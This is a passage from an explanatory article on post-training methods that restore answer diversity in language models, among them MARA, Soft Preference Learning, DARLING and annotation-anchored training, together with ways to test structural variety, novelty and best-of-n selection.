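MARA needs only a small change to existing code. In a test where the model should output 1 or 2, many MARA runs gave both numbers about equally often, while nearly all the ordinary runs ended up giving only one. The results for chat were less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on real user requests and compared it with models trained by standard methods. With the usual KL penalty, MARA raised the average number of distinct answers from 3.88 to 4.14, which is within the margin of error. With the penalty's direction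 reversed, MARA's average was 4.62. But embedding diversity was 0.186 and 0.193 in the two versions, no higher than with standard training and below the starting model's 0.220. If the count of distinct answers rises while embedding diversity stays flat, a developer should read the answers to check whether the new ones really differ.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, start from the fact that the KL penalty does two jobs. It rewards entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many answers, and it penalises answers that the reference model finds unlikely. Ordinary RLHF gives both the same weight, beta. Soft Preference Learning gives entropy its own weight, $\eta$, and the perfect solution becomes

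$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\eta}\; e^{r(y)/\eta}$$

In the college-admissions example, where 20% of people wanted the Pell Grant mentioned, ordinary RLHF with $\beta$ at 0.1 mentioned it about once in a million answers. With $\eta$ at 1, Soft Preference Learning would mention it 20% of the time. The method can also offset typicality bias. If the reward contains a bias of strength $\alpha$, the method raises the reference model's probabilities to the power $(\alpha+\beta)/\eta$. Setting $\eta$ to $\alpha+\beta$ makes that power 1, which removes the extra sharpening.

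This works like raising the temperature for whole answers instead of single words. Raising the temperature in the ordinary way makes a bad choice more likely at every word. In one of Slocum and colleagues' examples, a DPO model at a temperature of 1.4 began a story about a doctor but drifted into fragments of code, while their model wrote a coherent story and gave the doctor a less common name. On difficult mathematics problems, 30% to 40% of the DPO model's samples were duplicates, and their model's reasoning was more varied.

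Later tests were less favourable. Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, applied Soft Preference Learning to four models. On Llama 3.1 8B, it produced the least diverse answers of the methods compared. On that model and a smaller Llama, quality was lower after training than before. Developers should therefore test the method on their own model and stop if quality drops below its starting level.

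Pan and colleagues' own method looks for the model that spreads probability most evenly over answers while keeping the average reward at least as high as RLHF's. The solution is proportional to $e^{\lambda r(y)}$, where $\lambda$ depends on the required reward. This formula doesn't include the reference model, so answers with the same reward become equally likely, however rare they were before. In their tests, all four models produced more diverse answers than with RLHF, without a loss of quality. But if the reward model overrates some kind of nonsense, the reference model's preference for normal text no longer counteracts the error. When they train on a model's own answers, Pan and colleagues guard against a related problem by encouraging spread only when the answer is correct. They also offer a version that keeps a KL limit.

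Developers can also reward diversity directly, as DARLING does. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses determinantal point processes, which score a whole set of answers by the determinant of their table of similarities. For two answers with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1-s^2$. It is 0 for two copies of the same joke, 0.75 for two jokes with a similarity of 0.5, and 1 for two jokes with nothing in common. The model therefore gets no diversity reward for a duplicate, but anything that lowers the measured similarity can increase the reward, including a change of style that leaves the idea the same.

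For agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, variety can provide a backup when one strategy fails. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that always buys a laptop charger through the brand's page and fails if that page is blocked. The paper's method raises the reference model's probabilities for successful strategies to a power of 0.5 and trains towards the result, so a 90–10 split between two strategies becomes 75–25. In three test environments, agents trained this way succeeded more often, and in more distinct ways, than those trained with DPO or versions of DivPO.

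Some recent work lets users control how varied a model's answers are. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model with special tokens that each produce a different kind of answer. *PRISM* (2026) also gives access to several correct kinds of answer through a sampling control, and this kept answers varied during later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

### Changing what the model imitates

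Springer and colleagues try to prevent the loss during SFT by separating what an answer is about from how it is written. Their method, annotation-anchored training, has three steps:

1. During the base model's training, every document starts with a short description of its content, such as its topic, its type and the main action. The model learns to write varied descriptions and then matching text.
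2. During SFT, the example answers have descriptions too, but the training loss skips them. The model learns to write better answers without learning to prefer the narrow range of subjects in the examples.
3. When someone uses the model, it first writes a description and then an answer that fits it.

For the coffee prompt, the model might first write "night shift, hospital, rivalry" and then a joke about two nurses and a vending machine. With a 2.5-billion-parameter model, writing such details first closed at best about 85% of the gap in story diversity between ordinary SFT and the base model. Training on more SFT examples made the outputs of ordinary SFT models less varied, but it made the outputs of models that write the details first more varied.

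Most people can't afford this method because it requires a base model trained on annotated documents. Springer and colleagues also studied SFT, not preference optimization. A later stage that rewards the whole output could train the model to favour descriptions that lead to high scores. Repeated descriptions would be an early sign of this. If the descriptions vary but the stories don't, the model isn't using the descriptions.

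Skobelev and colleagues use ordinary SFT on examples from many people. They compare how often two of a model's answers match with how often two people's answers match, so a ratio of 1 means human-level variety. Before this training, three of their four small assistants gave matching answers on social surveys more often than people did. With enough data, all four ended with ratios close to 1. On programming problems, the ratios moved towards 1 from both above and below, so a model that had been more varied than people became less varied.

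They also proved that the gap between the two matching probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human answers to the model's. Suppose two people's answers match 10% of the time, as they would with ten equally common answers. If the divergence is 0.01, the model's answers match at most 20% of the time, which is equivalent to at least five equally common answers. SFT directly reduces this divergence, so a good enough fit guarantees nearly human variety.

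A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee a good fit, however. A model could split its answers between two opinions that nobody holds and still match the variety of a population split between two others. Developers therefore need to compare the content of the model's answers with people's, on questions left out of training. They also need human writing, which is becoming hard to collect. Preference optimization afterwards could reduce the model's variety again. Surveys and short programs are much easier to match than fiction.

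### Testing the shape of a story

Most of these methods count distinct words or compare embeddings, and a model can improve on both while its stories keep the same structure. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, tested two structural features of stories: how they open and how their emotions rise and fall. Both became less varied even in a model trained with techniques meant to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training amplifies implicit preferences in the reward.

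One result like this doesn't show that every method fails, but developers can easily run a similar check. Suppose a model writes 16 stories with different settings, characters and vocabulary, but 12 open with someone waking up, two with dialogue, one with a letter and one with a storm. The chance that two openings match, calculated from these shares, is 0.59. The inverse of that, 1.7, is the effective number of different openings. If this number stays the same after training while embedding diversity rises, the method has changed the stories' surface but not their structure.

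Annotation-anchored training comes closest to passing such a test, because Springer and colleagues had a model label narrative structure as well as names, places, imagery and other features. But their main score averages eight features, so it could improve because names and places varied more, even if narrative structure hardly changed.

### More variety isn't more novelty

None of the gains described so far has been shown to be a gain in novelty. Verbalized Sampling's list of five coffee jokes includes the old pun about sad coffee being "depresso", so a varied list can still contain familiar jokes. Skobelev and colleagues aim for human variety, which includes jokes people already tell. Annotation-anchored training aims for the variety of the base model's training text.

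DivPO and MARA have a better claim to encouraging novelty, because they reward answers to which a model assigns low probability. But improbable text can be clumsy as well as original, and an answer that is rare for one assistant may be common elsewhere. Nik Khah and Bahreini found with a small model that prompting for improbable answers doesn't reliably produce them. GX-Chen and colleagues also used MARA to design drug-like molecules, and in one task it found about 4% more distinct high-scoring molecules. "Distinct" here means different from one another, not new to chemistry.

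A test of novelty would compare outputs from the same model with and without the remedy, matched for length and quality. Expert readers would rate the outputs' originality without knowing which had the remedy, and researchers would search existing work for close matches in plot or idea as well as wording.

### Generating many answers and choosing afterwards

People who care more about getting one exceptional answer than a good average can generate many answers and pick the best. This needs no retraining, but it works only if the answers differ, so it works best combined with one of the other methods.

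Using several models can help, but choosing the right one for each question is difficult. Liu and colleagues had 18 open models write 50 answers to each question and scored each model by the total quality of its distinct answers, as a percentage of the highest possible total. On real user requests, the best single model scored 23.8% and a randomly chosen model 18.1%. Picking the best model for each question in hindsight would have scored 33.0%, while a program trained to predict the best model reached 26.3%. On the test questions, the hindsight choices gave fewer distinct answers than the best single model (38.8 against 42.6), so their advantage came from better answers. A reward model judged quality, so the scores may undervalue unusual answers.

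The same problem affects anyone who uses a reward model or model judge to select outputs. Suppose two of 100 draft plots are excellent, and a selector keeps 10% of the others. If it has a 90% chance of keeping each excellent plot, a novelist gets a shortlist of about 12 plots, which includes at least one excellent plot 99% of the time. If the selector gives unusual work low scores and has only a 20% chance of keeping each excellent plot, the shortlist has about 10 plots and includes an excellent one only 36% of the time. The novelist can't tell from the shortlist which selector produced it, because in both cases most of the plots are ordinary.

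A selector for this purpose should therefore rarely reject excellent work, even if it lets through a fair amount of mediocre work. It should produce a shortlist for a person to read instead of a single winner, and remove near-duplicates so that one popular idea doesn't fill the list. Plots can't be checked automatically, but the novelist can test the selector by hiding some strong, unusual and little-known stories among the drafts, in the same format. If the selector drops most of them, reading a random sample of the drafts may work better.
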